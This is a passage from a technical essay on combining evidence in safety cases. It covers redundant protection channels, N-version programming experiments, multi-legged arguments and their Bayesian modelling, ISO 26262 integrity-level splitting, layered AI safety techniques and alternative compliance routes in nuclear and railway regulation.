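| 1 failure in 1,000,000 demands | More than these claims provide | Faulty | None from this argument |

The plant is the same in every row, so a drawing of it can't show which rule to use. With the lenient target, independence only affected how much confidence the second device added, but with the stricter target, the parent claim doesn't follow without a limit on shared failures.

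That limit is often the hardest of the three claims to support. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. They also think subjective arguments are too weak to justify it.

### False alarms and voting

The same two channels form a conjunctive step if the claim is that the reactor won't shut down without cause. Suppose both channels can shut the reactor down. Either can then do so by mistake, so the claim needs both to stay quiet. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, and Confidence*, gives the probability of a spurious shutdown as

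p_A + p_B − p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are now the chances of a false alarm from each channel. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the plant has a 1.99% chance of a spurious shutdown. The second channel has made matters worse. Shared causes help a little here, because if the channels always gave false alarms together the chance would be only 1%.

A spurious shutdown may cost only money, but in some systems it is dangerous. Rushby accepts a monitor that might wrongly warn a pilot about fuel, but not one that might wrongly restart the flight displays.

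Precautions against false alarms can also disable a backup. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on its way from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 and landed safely at Amsterdam. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had put the apparently healthier of its two fuel computers in control, but that computer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The same mistaken way of judging a computer's health had disabled both the fuel control and the warning.

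Designers who want protection against both kinds of failure often use three channels and act when two agree. The next table compares the designs when each channel misses one demand in 1,000 and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. In each case, 5% of the failures affect every channel at once.

| Design | Missed demands, per million | Chance of a spurious shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1% |
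| One out of two | 51 | 1.94% |
| Two out of three | 53 | 0.08% |

Voting barely reduces protection and removes most of the false alarms. Shared causes account for most of the remaining failures in both columns.

An assessor may also want to combine confidence figures for a two-out-of-three system. Suppose the parent claim is that at least two channels are sound, and confidence in the three is a, b and c, from highest to lowest. Any pair of sound channels is enough to support the claim, as with the three pressure sensors earlier. Taking the minimum within each pair gives b, c and c, and the maximum of these is b, the second-highest confidence.

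If at least two of three channels must be sound, and confidence in them is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, taking the minimum for each "and" and the maximum for each "or" gives 0.90. This is exact if the doubts are nested, so that the best channel is unsound only when the others are too. Otherwise the correct figure may be higher or lower. It is 0.967 if the channels are independent, but 0.85 if there is a 5% chance that only the first and third are unsound and a 10% chance that only the second and third are. The minimum makes the result too high and the maximum makes it too low, and which error is larger depends on how the channels are related.

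### An experiment with 27 programs

Copies of a program contain the same faults, so running two copies gives no protection against mistakes in the code. In N-version programming, different programmers each write a version from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Early calculations of the benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

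Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check a list of mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out a common fault from all of them.

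Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program. They counted a run as a failure if the version crashed or any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the versions had failed independently. The difference was far too large to be chance, since Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51 and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

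Versions written at different universities still failed together. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

Some programmers made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed on all 37 of the inputs on which the second failed. Pairing the two versions would therefore have prevented none of the better version's failures from this fault, and in that situation the maximum is exact.

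Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They said that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, not that it never works.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of the method, and some of his former students at UCLA objected to the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers them, but Knight and Leveson chose the quotations, so the account is one-sided. The critics' main objections were that the problem was too small, the development process too casual and the 200 acceptance tests too few. They also pointed to an experiment at UCLA in which identical faults had been rare.

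Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA researchers counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. Their best evidence is a NASA study by Eckhardt and colleagues, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. It used 20 programs and a development process close to the one the critics preferred, and one of the critics took part.

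Mark Joseph had a more reasonable objection to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They counted any failure by a majority of versions, but he argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make the same error. The right way to count depends on the parent claim. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed. Disagreement is harmless for the claim that no train gets a false green light, but it is dangerous in an aircraft that needs a correct output to stay in the air.

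The experiment also showed a benefit from redundancy. On average, one version failed on 0.0007 of inputs and a group of three failed on 0.00004, about a 17-fold improvement. The versions' individual failure counts imply that the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if the versions had failed independently. In the NASA study, redundancy reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

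In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents attempted 69 versions in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of the versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions tested the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Versions from different agents and in different languages shared this mistake.

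Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 versions. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a group, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. They describe this as the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But more than half of the single-version failures came from one bad program, and without it the single-version average would have been 173. The groups that failed did so about 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting was therefore effective against one bad program but did little about the mistake that many versions shared.

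### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so someone could reasonably claim that its design had no faults.

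Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never fail because of a design fault, however long it operates. They leave aside failures of hardware components. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the chance that B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would deal with the demand.
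2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on one demand doesn't change the chance that B is imperfect, because B either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the demand.

The chance of system failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B. The third step would not work for two ordinary channels, because a failure of A might mean that the demand was hard and B was more likely to fail too. The second step already allows for this by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

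In practice, assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. If A failed a test, they might wonder whether the developers had misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a further probability, C, and assume that the system certainly fails if one of these shared problems exists. The result is

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

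where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates when there is no shared problem. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B. Both C and the product P_A × P_B are then 10⁻⁵, so the system fails on at most about two demands in 100,000.

Better channels would not help much. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total just above 10⁻⁵. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for claims about common-cause faults, so assessors there could not easily justify a smaller C. Littlewood and Rushby admit that C may be too pessimistic because it covers both real common causes and connections between the assessors' beliefs. They also acknowledge that nobody has much experience estimating the probability that a channel is imperfect.

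Another approach, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, avoids C. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴. If both claims are true, the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in the result. Littlewood and Povyakalo call this "multiply the claims and add the doubts". It is a conjunctive step that sums the doubts, and it holds even if the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are dependent on each other.

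The assessor still has up to 15% doubt about whether the failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁸, and the calculation puts no limit on how high it might be otherwise. The result therefore doesn't mean that the chance of failure on the next demand is 10⁻⁸.

### Splitting an integrity level

For redundancy in road vehicles, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 uses grades instead of probabilities. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. Below A is QM, which requires only ordinary quality management. A developer may split an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements as B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Each element must meet the original safety requirement on its own, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

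For example, suppose a parking brake must never engage by itself at motorway speed. A controller blocks the command when the car is moving, and a separate circuit cuts power to the brake motor. Either can prevent the accident, but if the developer has built each element to ASIL B, neither has the rigour that ASIL D requires. The step to the claim that the design meets the requirement at ASIL D is therefore conjunctive rather than disjunctive. It requires three sub-claims: the B-level claim for the controller, the B-level claim for the circuit and the claim that they are independent.

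The standard uses a special rule to get D from B and B, because the minimum and maximum of the two are both B. The rule works like addition. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, each permitted combination for ASIL D adds up to 4. Adding levels would be equivalent to multiplying failure probabilities if each level reduced the probability by the same factor. The standard doesn't define the levels this way, but the comparison helps explain why the rule requires independence. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, the developer must build both to the original level.

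In the combination of D with QM, the D element has all the required rigour by itself, so the argument needs only the claim about that element, provided the QM element cannot interfere with it. Splitting the requirement doesn't relax the original targets for random hardware failures in any combination.

### Layered safeguards for AI

Some AI developers also rely on several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if the techniques always fail together, in which case using ten is no safer than using one.

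Even a small fraction of shared failures would greatly raise the joint failure probability. If 5% of each technique's failures came from causes that made all ten fail, the beta-factor model would give a joint failure probability of about 0.005. That is 50 million times 10⁻¹⁰, and only half the 0.01 failure probability that Dung and Mai give for a single, more reliable technique.

They call techniques redundant when each is "meant to be sufficient to ensure safety". An assessor should ask whether the developer claims this for each layer, and for what target. A technique that fails one time in ten cannot meet a strict limit on catastrophic harm by itself. If the developer relies on the combined figure, the step is conjunctive because it needs the claims about all ten techniques and a claim about their shared failures. The maximum would be appropriate only if at least one layer met the target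 alone. If two layers deal with different kinds of harm, they aren't redundant, and the argument needs both.

Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of these failures are common to several techniques. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires, which could undermine techniques that have little in common technically. The analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible common causes but doesn't measure how often the techniques would fail together. Dung and Mai also warn that some techniques may be hard to combine because they assume different training methods, and two techniques can count as two layers only if one system can use both.

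## Several lines of evidence for one claim

Engineers often support a claim with a multi-legged argument, which has two or more legs, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Suppose the reactor's operator claims that the software in the electronic trip fails on at most one demand in 1,000. For one leg, engineers run the software on thousands of simulated demands and count the failures. For the other, they prove mathematically that the program meets its specification.

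Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe four kinds of two-legged argument:

- A proof and a statistical test, as in the British defence standard 00-55.
- Evidence about how the developers worked and evidence about the finished product.
- A long main argument and a simple one that covers its weak points, as in British civil aviation rules for air traffic software.
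- The same evidence, judged by two teams that don't talk to each other.

Another line of evidence can guard against a doubtful assumption being wrong. For example, a proof does not support the claim if the specification misstates what the plant needs, but tests may reveal the mistake. Another line can also add confidence when one method would take too long to provide enough by itself.

### Three readings of the same two legs

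Suppose an assessor would have confidence 0.81 in the claim about the trip software after seeing only the tests, and 0.90 after seeing only the proof. How confident should the assessor be after seeing both?

If we read the argument as a disjunction, one sound leg is enough, so confidence is at least 0.90, and 0.981 if the legs are independent. If we read it as a conjunction, both legs must be sound. The chance of that is at most 0.81, so the operator could have claimed higher confidence by leaving out the tests.

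Under the reading called fusion, both legs are information about one question, and the assessor revises a single opinion as each result arrives. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, which are confidence divided by doubt:

odds after both = starting odds × strength of the tests × strength of the proof.

The strength of a result is how many times more likely the result is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose the assessor started with confidence 0.50, which is odds of 1. The tests alone would raise the odds to 0.81/0.19 = 4.26, and the proof alone would raise them to 9. Together they would give odds of 38.4, or confidence 0.975.

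The difference between the readings is clearer when evidence counts against the claim. Suppose the proof attempt uncovers discrepancies that nobody can explain, and that this result alone would lower the assessor's confidence from 0.50 to 0.20.

| Reading | Tests 0.81, proof 0.90 | Tests 0.81, proof attempt 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction, maximum | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Disjunction, product of doubts | 0.981 | 0.848 |
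| Conjunction, highest possible | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Fusion, starting from 0.50 | 0.975 | 0.52 |

If one line of evidence gives a worrying result, multiplying the doubts increases confidence in the claim, and taking the maximum leaves confidence unchanged. Only fusion lowers confidence without rejecting the claim because of that one result.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine two of the readings, as in their example of testing and static analysis. Assessors must first judge every leg sound. Confidence then comes from the union of the concerns that the legs remove. If the legs are independent, the overall doubt is the product of the doubts about each leg. Assessors use the conjunction to decide whether the claim can be accepted, and the union to estimate how likely an accepted claim is to be wrong. In the bad-news example, they would reject the proof leg and so would not calculate confidence.

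Bloomfield and Littlewood compare an argument with two legs, or lines of evidence, to a protection system with two channels. Assessors reject the claim if either leg fails, so they accept a false claim only if both legs wrongly pass. They also reject more true claims, just as a second channel causes more false alarms. If each leg fails for 10% of good systems, independently of the other, assessors reject 19% of them.

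Requiring every leg also forces a review if one later fails, whereas if either leg were enough, the case would automatically stand on the other. If the tests turn out to have misrepresented real demands, the engineers may have misunderstood the plant in other ways too, so the specification behind the proof should be rechecked.

The union is harder to defend when each confidence figure includes what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the assessor started at 0.70 instead of 0.50. The tests then cut the doubt from 0.30 to 0.19, or by about a third. Cutting the 0.10 doubt left by the proof by a third leaves roughly 0.06, and the exact calculation gives a confidence of 0.943. Multiplying the doubts still gives 0.981, because it treats the tests as having cut the doubt from 1 to 0.19. Multiplying is right if 0.81 is the chance that the tests establish the claim, but not if it is the assessor's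 overall confidence in the claim after seeing them.

### Two legs in British nuclear regulation

The safety case for Sizewell B used a two-legged argument for the software in the primary protection system, following the "special case" procedure in the regulator's 1992 principles. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite it as an example of combining a process leg, about the quality of the development work, with a product leg, about analysis and testing of the finished software.

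The Office for Nuclear Regulation now calls the legs "production excellence" and "independent confidence building". In its Safety Assessment Principles, it expects both when a safety system's reliability depends on software. The software should be developed well and the finished product should be checked independently, and neither leg can replace the other. If the development process had weaknesses, the operator should add measures that address them. The principles are guidance for inspectors, not law, but an operator who offered only one leg would have to justify leaving out the other.

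"Independent" here describes the people who do the checking. The two legs can still be wrong in the same circumstances if both teams rely on the same mistaken requirements.

### How dependence limits the gain

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate what such shared mistakes cost. They divide a leg into a claim, some evidence and the assumptions that connect them. If a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, provided that the tests represent real demands and that the demands are independent of each other. If there is a 1% chance that these assumptions are false, and the assessor gives the claim no credit in that case, the doubt is

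0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.0199.

A small doubt about the assumptions has doubled the total. More testing can reduce only the first term, so it cannot bring the total below 0.01.

Their next example uses larger doubts. Each of two testing legs leaves doubt of 0.1 even if its assumptions are true, and each set of assumptions has a 0.1 chance of being false. Confidence from one leg is then 0.81. With two legs, the result depends on r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false:

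doubt = 0.1 × (1 − r) + r.

For a testing leg and a proof, the proof leaves no doubt if its own assumptions are true, so the first term counts only the cases where the proof's assumptions are false and the tests' are true:

doubt = 0.1 × (0.1 − r) + r.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two testing legs | Confidence from tests and a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
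| 0.01 (as if independent) | 0.891 | 0.981 |
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.945 |
| 0.10 (always false together) | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Bloomfield and Littlewood give the figures for two testing legs and the 0.981, and the other three figures follow from their formula. In the bottom row, two testing legs give no more confidence than one, and a proof with tests gives no more than the proof alone.

The column for two testing legs stops at 0.90 because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound legs support the claim no more strongly than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, the figure with independent assumptions would be 0.972. They call treating the claim as certain perhaps unrealistically optimistic, and the truth for two good test campaigns probably lies between these two cases.

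Bloomfield and Littlewood also consider designing the legs so that their assumptions fail in different circumstances. But halving r from 0.01 to 0.005 raises confidence only from 0.891 to 0.8955, and each leg may need more evidence if it rests on weaker assumptions. Even a large and competitive community can share mistakes. They cite Henrion and Fischhoff, who found that physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of measured physical constants for more than a century.

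### Littlewood and Wright's network

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a proof and a test campaign with a Bayesian network. It has six variables:

- the software's true probability of failure on a demand
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle, which judges the test results, is correct
- the outcome of the proof
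- the outcome of the tests
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

The specification influences the software, the oracle and the proof. The software's true quality influences the results of both the testing leg and the proof leg, while the oracle influences only the tests. Both legs can therefore go wrong together if the specification and the oracle are both wrong.

To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assume that the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong, and that the tests never report a failure if the oracle is wrong. If the oracle is correct, software that fails with probability s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Even if the specification is correct, the proof can wrongly reject perfect software or accept imperfect software, with separate small probabilities.

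Littlewood and Wright calculate the doubt that remains after both legs succeed. They multiply the prior probability of each combination of software quality, specification and oracle by the chance that the proof would succeed and the chance that the tests would pass, then add up the products. The doubt is the share of this total that comes from combinations in which the software fails more than once in 1,000 demands. The model has twelve adjustable parameters, and they solve it with formulas so that they can see why each result occurs.

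In one example, there is a 70% chance that the specification and oracle are both correct. There is a 10% chance for each of the other three cases, in which only the specification is wrong, only the oracle is wrong, or both are wrong. After 4,602 tests without a failure, the doubt is 0.074. A successful proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the tests and proof together leave 0.062. Adding the proof to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt that remained after testing.

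Their best-known example is more encouraging. The proof and the tests each leave a doubt of 0.12, and together they leave 0.045, a reduction of almost two-thirds. But Littlewood and Wright describe the specification and oracle in this example as positively associated, with a covariance of 0.075, and the probabilities they print have a covariance of −0.075. The oracle has a 38% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 71% chance if the specification is wrong. That would be a strange thing to believe, because testers usually derive the oracle from the specification. Running their formulas with other associations gives a less favourable picture:

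| Association between specification and oracle | Doubt after proof | Doubt after tests | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (the published figures) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| None | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| Positive, as the text describes | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

With the positive association, the additional leg removes about a quarter of the doubt. Multiplying the doubts would give about 0.015 in every row. Even with no association, this is too low by a factor of more than four, mainly because the assessor had a doubt of only about 0.20 before seeing either leg, and multiplying counts that initial confidence twice.

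### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can also reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an assessor begins with confidence 0.996 that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The software then passes all 17,921 tests, and the assessor's confidence falls to 0.668.

The assessor had expected the software to be good but not perfect. If the specification was correct, the likely failure rate was about four in 10,000, so the tests should have produced around seven failures. Finding none suggests that the oracle is missing them, and the probability that it is wrong rises from under 1% to 47%. In this example, a wrong oracle usually means the specification is also wrong, and software built to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable.

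An additional leg can have the same effect. Littlewood and Wright found parameters for which the tests and the proof each raise confidence when used alone, but adding the proof to the tests lowers it:

| | No proof | Successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.8001 | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.9996 | 0.9671 |

The assessor here is almost certain that the specification is correct, but thinks that software built to it has only about a 1% chance of being perfect. A proof should therefore nearly always fail if the specification is correct, but it is assumed to always succeed if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%. The tests offer little reassurance because a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle.

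The proof helps when the assessor has no test results, because it removes a large doubt about whether the software meets a correct specification. The tests remove most of the same doubt, so once the assessor has their results, the proof does little except raise suspicion.

Littlewood and Wright put more weight on a different part of the explanation, that passing the tests casts doubt on the oracle and therefore on the specification. By their figures, however, passing the tests raises doubt about the specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and nearly all of the overall increase comes from the proof.

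They say some of the parameters are unlikely to match what real experts believe, and that their cautious assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They found no case in which adding successful tests to a helpful proof lowered confidence, and suspect that this cannot happen in their model. For the stricter claim that the software never fails, they prove that successful tests cannot lower confidence.

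The example with 17,921 tests is the more useful warning because it only requires an assessor to expect a few failures and see none. Engineers could check for a faulty oracle by planting known faults in a copy of the software and seeing whether the tests catch them.

### When varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem through the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. The thesis is a natural reason to use different kinds of legs, but it has exceptions.

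*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood. For the other suspects, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

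The tests for hair and blood have nothing in common, yet combining their results doesn't add support. Stegenga and Menon conclude that using different methods or materials doesn't guarantee additional support. It is guaranteed if each result favours the hypothesis and the results are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The strengths of the results then multiply, as in the fusion formula. Stegenga and Menon admit that scientists can seldom check this condition. In a safety case, the condition fails if a misunderstood requirement would let bad software pass both the tests and the proof.

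Methods that seem separate may share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using several techniques saw a structure in bacteria that they named the mesosome. Most scientists now think the researchers created it when they prepared their samples. A shared step doesn't always lead to a false conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA can transform bacteria. Critics objected that all six depended on the same purified sample, which might have contained traces of protein. The conclusion turned out to be right, but the six results supported it less strongly than they appeared to.

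Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, separate two kinds of variety: reports can come from different sources or concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In their model, a source is either reliable or biased, and a biased source always gives the same answer.

One of their numerical examples might describe an auditor judging whether a supplier is exceptionally careful. Careful suppliers deliver 33% of their modules without defects, and other suppliers deliver 1%. The auditor has a 75% chance of being reliable and about an 8% chance of praising everything. Someone who starts with confidence 0.50 in the supplier reaches 0.79 after the auditor reports one faultless module. Confidence then drops to 0.67 if the auditor reports a second faultless module, but stays at 0.79 if the auditor only repeats the report about the first.

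Even a careful supplier is less likely to show two rare signs in a row than one. The chance that the auditor praises everything rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second, which makes both reports less convincing.

Such reversals occur in 28% of the model's possible combinations of parameter values when the reports share a source, and in 18% when the sources are independent. These percentages don't measure how often reversals occur in practice. The reversals also require a sign that is more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true.

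Using separate sources was a safer way to vary the evidence. Two fully independent sources always confirmed the hypothesis more strongly than one shared source, although Claveau and Grenier found exceptions when the sources were only partly independent. An operator who can make only one improvement should therefore usually add a new assessor or tool rather than ask the same one about something else.

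### Mixing "and", "or" and fusion

A real argument may need all three ways of combining support. Herd and colleagues work through a small example in Subjective Logic, where an opinion consists of belief for the claim, disbelief against it and uncertainty committed to neither. If an assessor has r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

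Eighteen favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. To turn an opinion into one probability, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief.

In the example, the top claim, G1, holds only if both G2 and G3 hold. G2 states that the developers have mitigated a hazard, and G4 and G5 both inform the judgement of whether G2 is true. G3 holds if either of two alternative mitigation measures works, and G6 and G7 are the claims about those measures. Three items of evidence support G4, G6 and G7, but no evidence supports G5.

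In the partial-confidence scenario, the opinions about the evidence, written as (belief, disbelief, uncertainty), are (0.9, 0, 0.1) for G4, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for G6 and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for G7. Every link in the argument is also uncertain. Even if the support is certainly true, belief in the conclusion is only 0.95, so each link here multiplies belief by roughly 0.95.

| Claim | Support | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
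|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 | Evidence | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| G5 | None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G2 | Fusion of G4 and G5 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| G6 | Evidence | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| G7 | Evidence | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| G3 | G6 or G7 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| G1 | G2 and G3 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

G5 adds nothing to G2, because fusing an opinion with complete uncertainty leaves it unchanged. Belief falls from 0.86 to 0.82 only because of the link. For G3, the "or" rule gives belief

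0.76 + 0.57 − 0.76 × 0.57 = 0.90,

and the link lowers it to 0.85. For G1, multiplying the two beliefs would give 0.82 × 0.85 = 0.70. Subjective Logic's "and" rule also converts part of the uncertainty into belief, using the base rates. With base rates of one half, that raises the figure to about 0.78, and the last link brings it down to 0.74.

The probability that the top claim is true would be about 0.85 with a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.78 with a base rate of 0.2, so it is not the same as the 0.74. The difference between 0.85 and 0.78 shows how much the answer still depends on what the assessor assumed without evidence.

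The disbelief of 0.05 also needs careful interpretation. Herd and colleagues treat a conclusion as certainly false if its support is false, a choice they call conservative. This suits a claim that can't be true without its support, but applying it to ordinary evidence is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. An invalid test report should make the assessor more uncertain, not more convinced that the software is unsafe.

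Because G5 is empty, the example doesn't show how fusion combines two real sources. Suppose G5 had the same opinion as G4, based on separate evidence. Cumulative fusion, the rule for independent sources, would raise the combined belief from 0.86 to 0.92, as if the assessor had collected twice as many observations. The "or" rule would give 0.98. That would be too high here because both sources address the same question, whereas G6 and G7 concern two different measures, either of which would be enough.

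Now suppose G5 came from the same data as G4, perhaps as a second performance measure calculated from the same test images. Cumulative fusion would still give 0.92 for G2's combined support, and belief in the top claim would rise from 0.74 to about 0.77 without any new observations. Herd and colleagues warn that evidence often overlaps because several measures may use the same data set or the same AI model. For dependent evidence they suggest averaging fusion, which would keep G2's combined support at 0.86. When two sources share only some of their data, the right figure lies between 0.86 and 0.92, and they leave a systematic way of finding it to future work.

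## Alternative compliance routes, and why finished safety cases contain few alternatives

In the earlier examples, the design of the plant or the nature of the evidence decided whether one sub-claim was enough. A regulator can also decide this by rule, much as a bank decides to accept either a passport or both a driving licence and a recent utility bill as proof of identity. Some safety regulators and standards bodies offer several routes to compliance, each with its own requirements. A developer has to meet every requirement on one route, so the step within a route is conjunctive and the step that joins the routes is disjunctive.

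The rule makes that step disjunctive only for the claim "the plant complies". To reach "the plant is safe", the argument also needs the side-claim that compliance by the chosen route makes the plant safe enough. Confidence in this side-claim can differ between routes. For example, following an old code of practice might still count as compliance after engineers have discovered a hazard it doesn't cover.

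### Keeping each route whole

Suppose a regulator accepts two compliance routes for the reactor's relief valve. On the analysis route, engineers study every way the valve could fail, and staff inspect it monthly. On the record route, the operator supplies ten years of failure data for the same type of valve, and staff inspect it yearly. The operator trusts the engineers' study but doubts that staff will keep up monthly inspections. The failure data has gaps, but yearly inspections would be easy.

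| Requirement | Analysis route | Record route | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the valve fails | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Inspections | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The rule for routes is to take the minimum within each route, then the maximum across routes:

max(min(0.95, 0.60), min(0.60, 0.95)) = 0.60.

Picking the better route for each requirement reverses the order of the two operations:

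min(max(0.95, 0.60), max(0.60, 0.95)) = 0.95.

The 0.95 applies to a valve with an engineers' study and yearly inspections, a combination the regulator never accepted. Yearly inspections are enough on the record route because ten years of data show how quickly the valve wears. The study route lacks that data, so staff have to inspect monthly to catch unexpected wear.

Mixing routes can never lower the result, because it takes the highest figure available for each requirement. Longer lists of requirements allow more combinations. Two routes with ten matching requirements allow 1,024, but the regulator accepts only the two that follow a single route throughout.

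The rule works on ordered grades, but if the figures are probabilities, 0.60 is the highest possible value for either route. The doubts on each route add up to 0.45, so an operator who commits to one route can be between 0.55 and 0.60 confident of meeting it. Adding the doubts within each route, then taking the higher of the two resulting confidences, gives 0.55, which does not overstate the operator's confidence however the claims are related.

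An operator who pursues both routes in full may do better. If all four figures are independent, each route has a 0.57 chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.82. But the operator must then attempt both sets of inspections, and compliance still requires completing one whole route.

### Railways: a choice for each hazard

Regulation 402/2013 (European Commission, 2013) sets a common method for assessing changes to railways and gives companies three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The company that proposes a change can follow a code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. It may use "one or more" of these, and the independent assessor is not allowed to impose one.

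Each principle has its own conditions. For a comparison, the existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval in the country concerned. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work under similar operating and environmental conditions. A company that meets only three of these four conditions can't make up for the missing one by showing that the new system follows part of a code.

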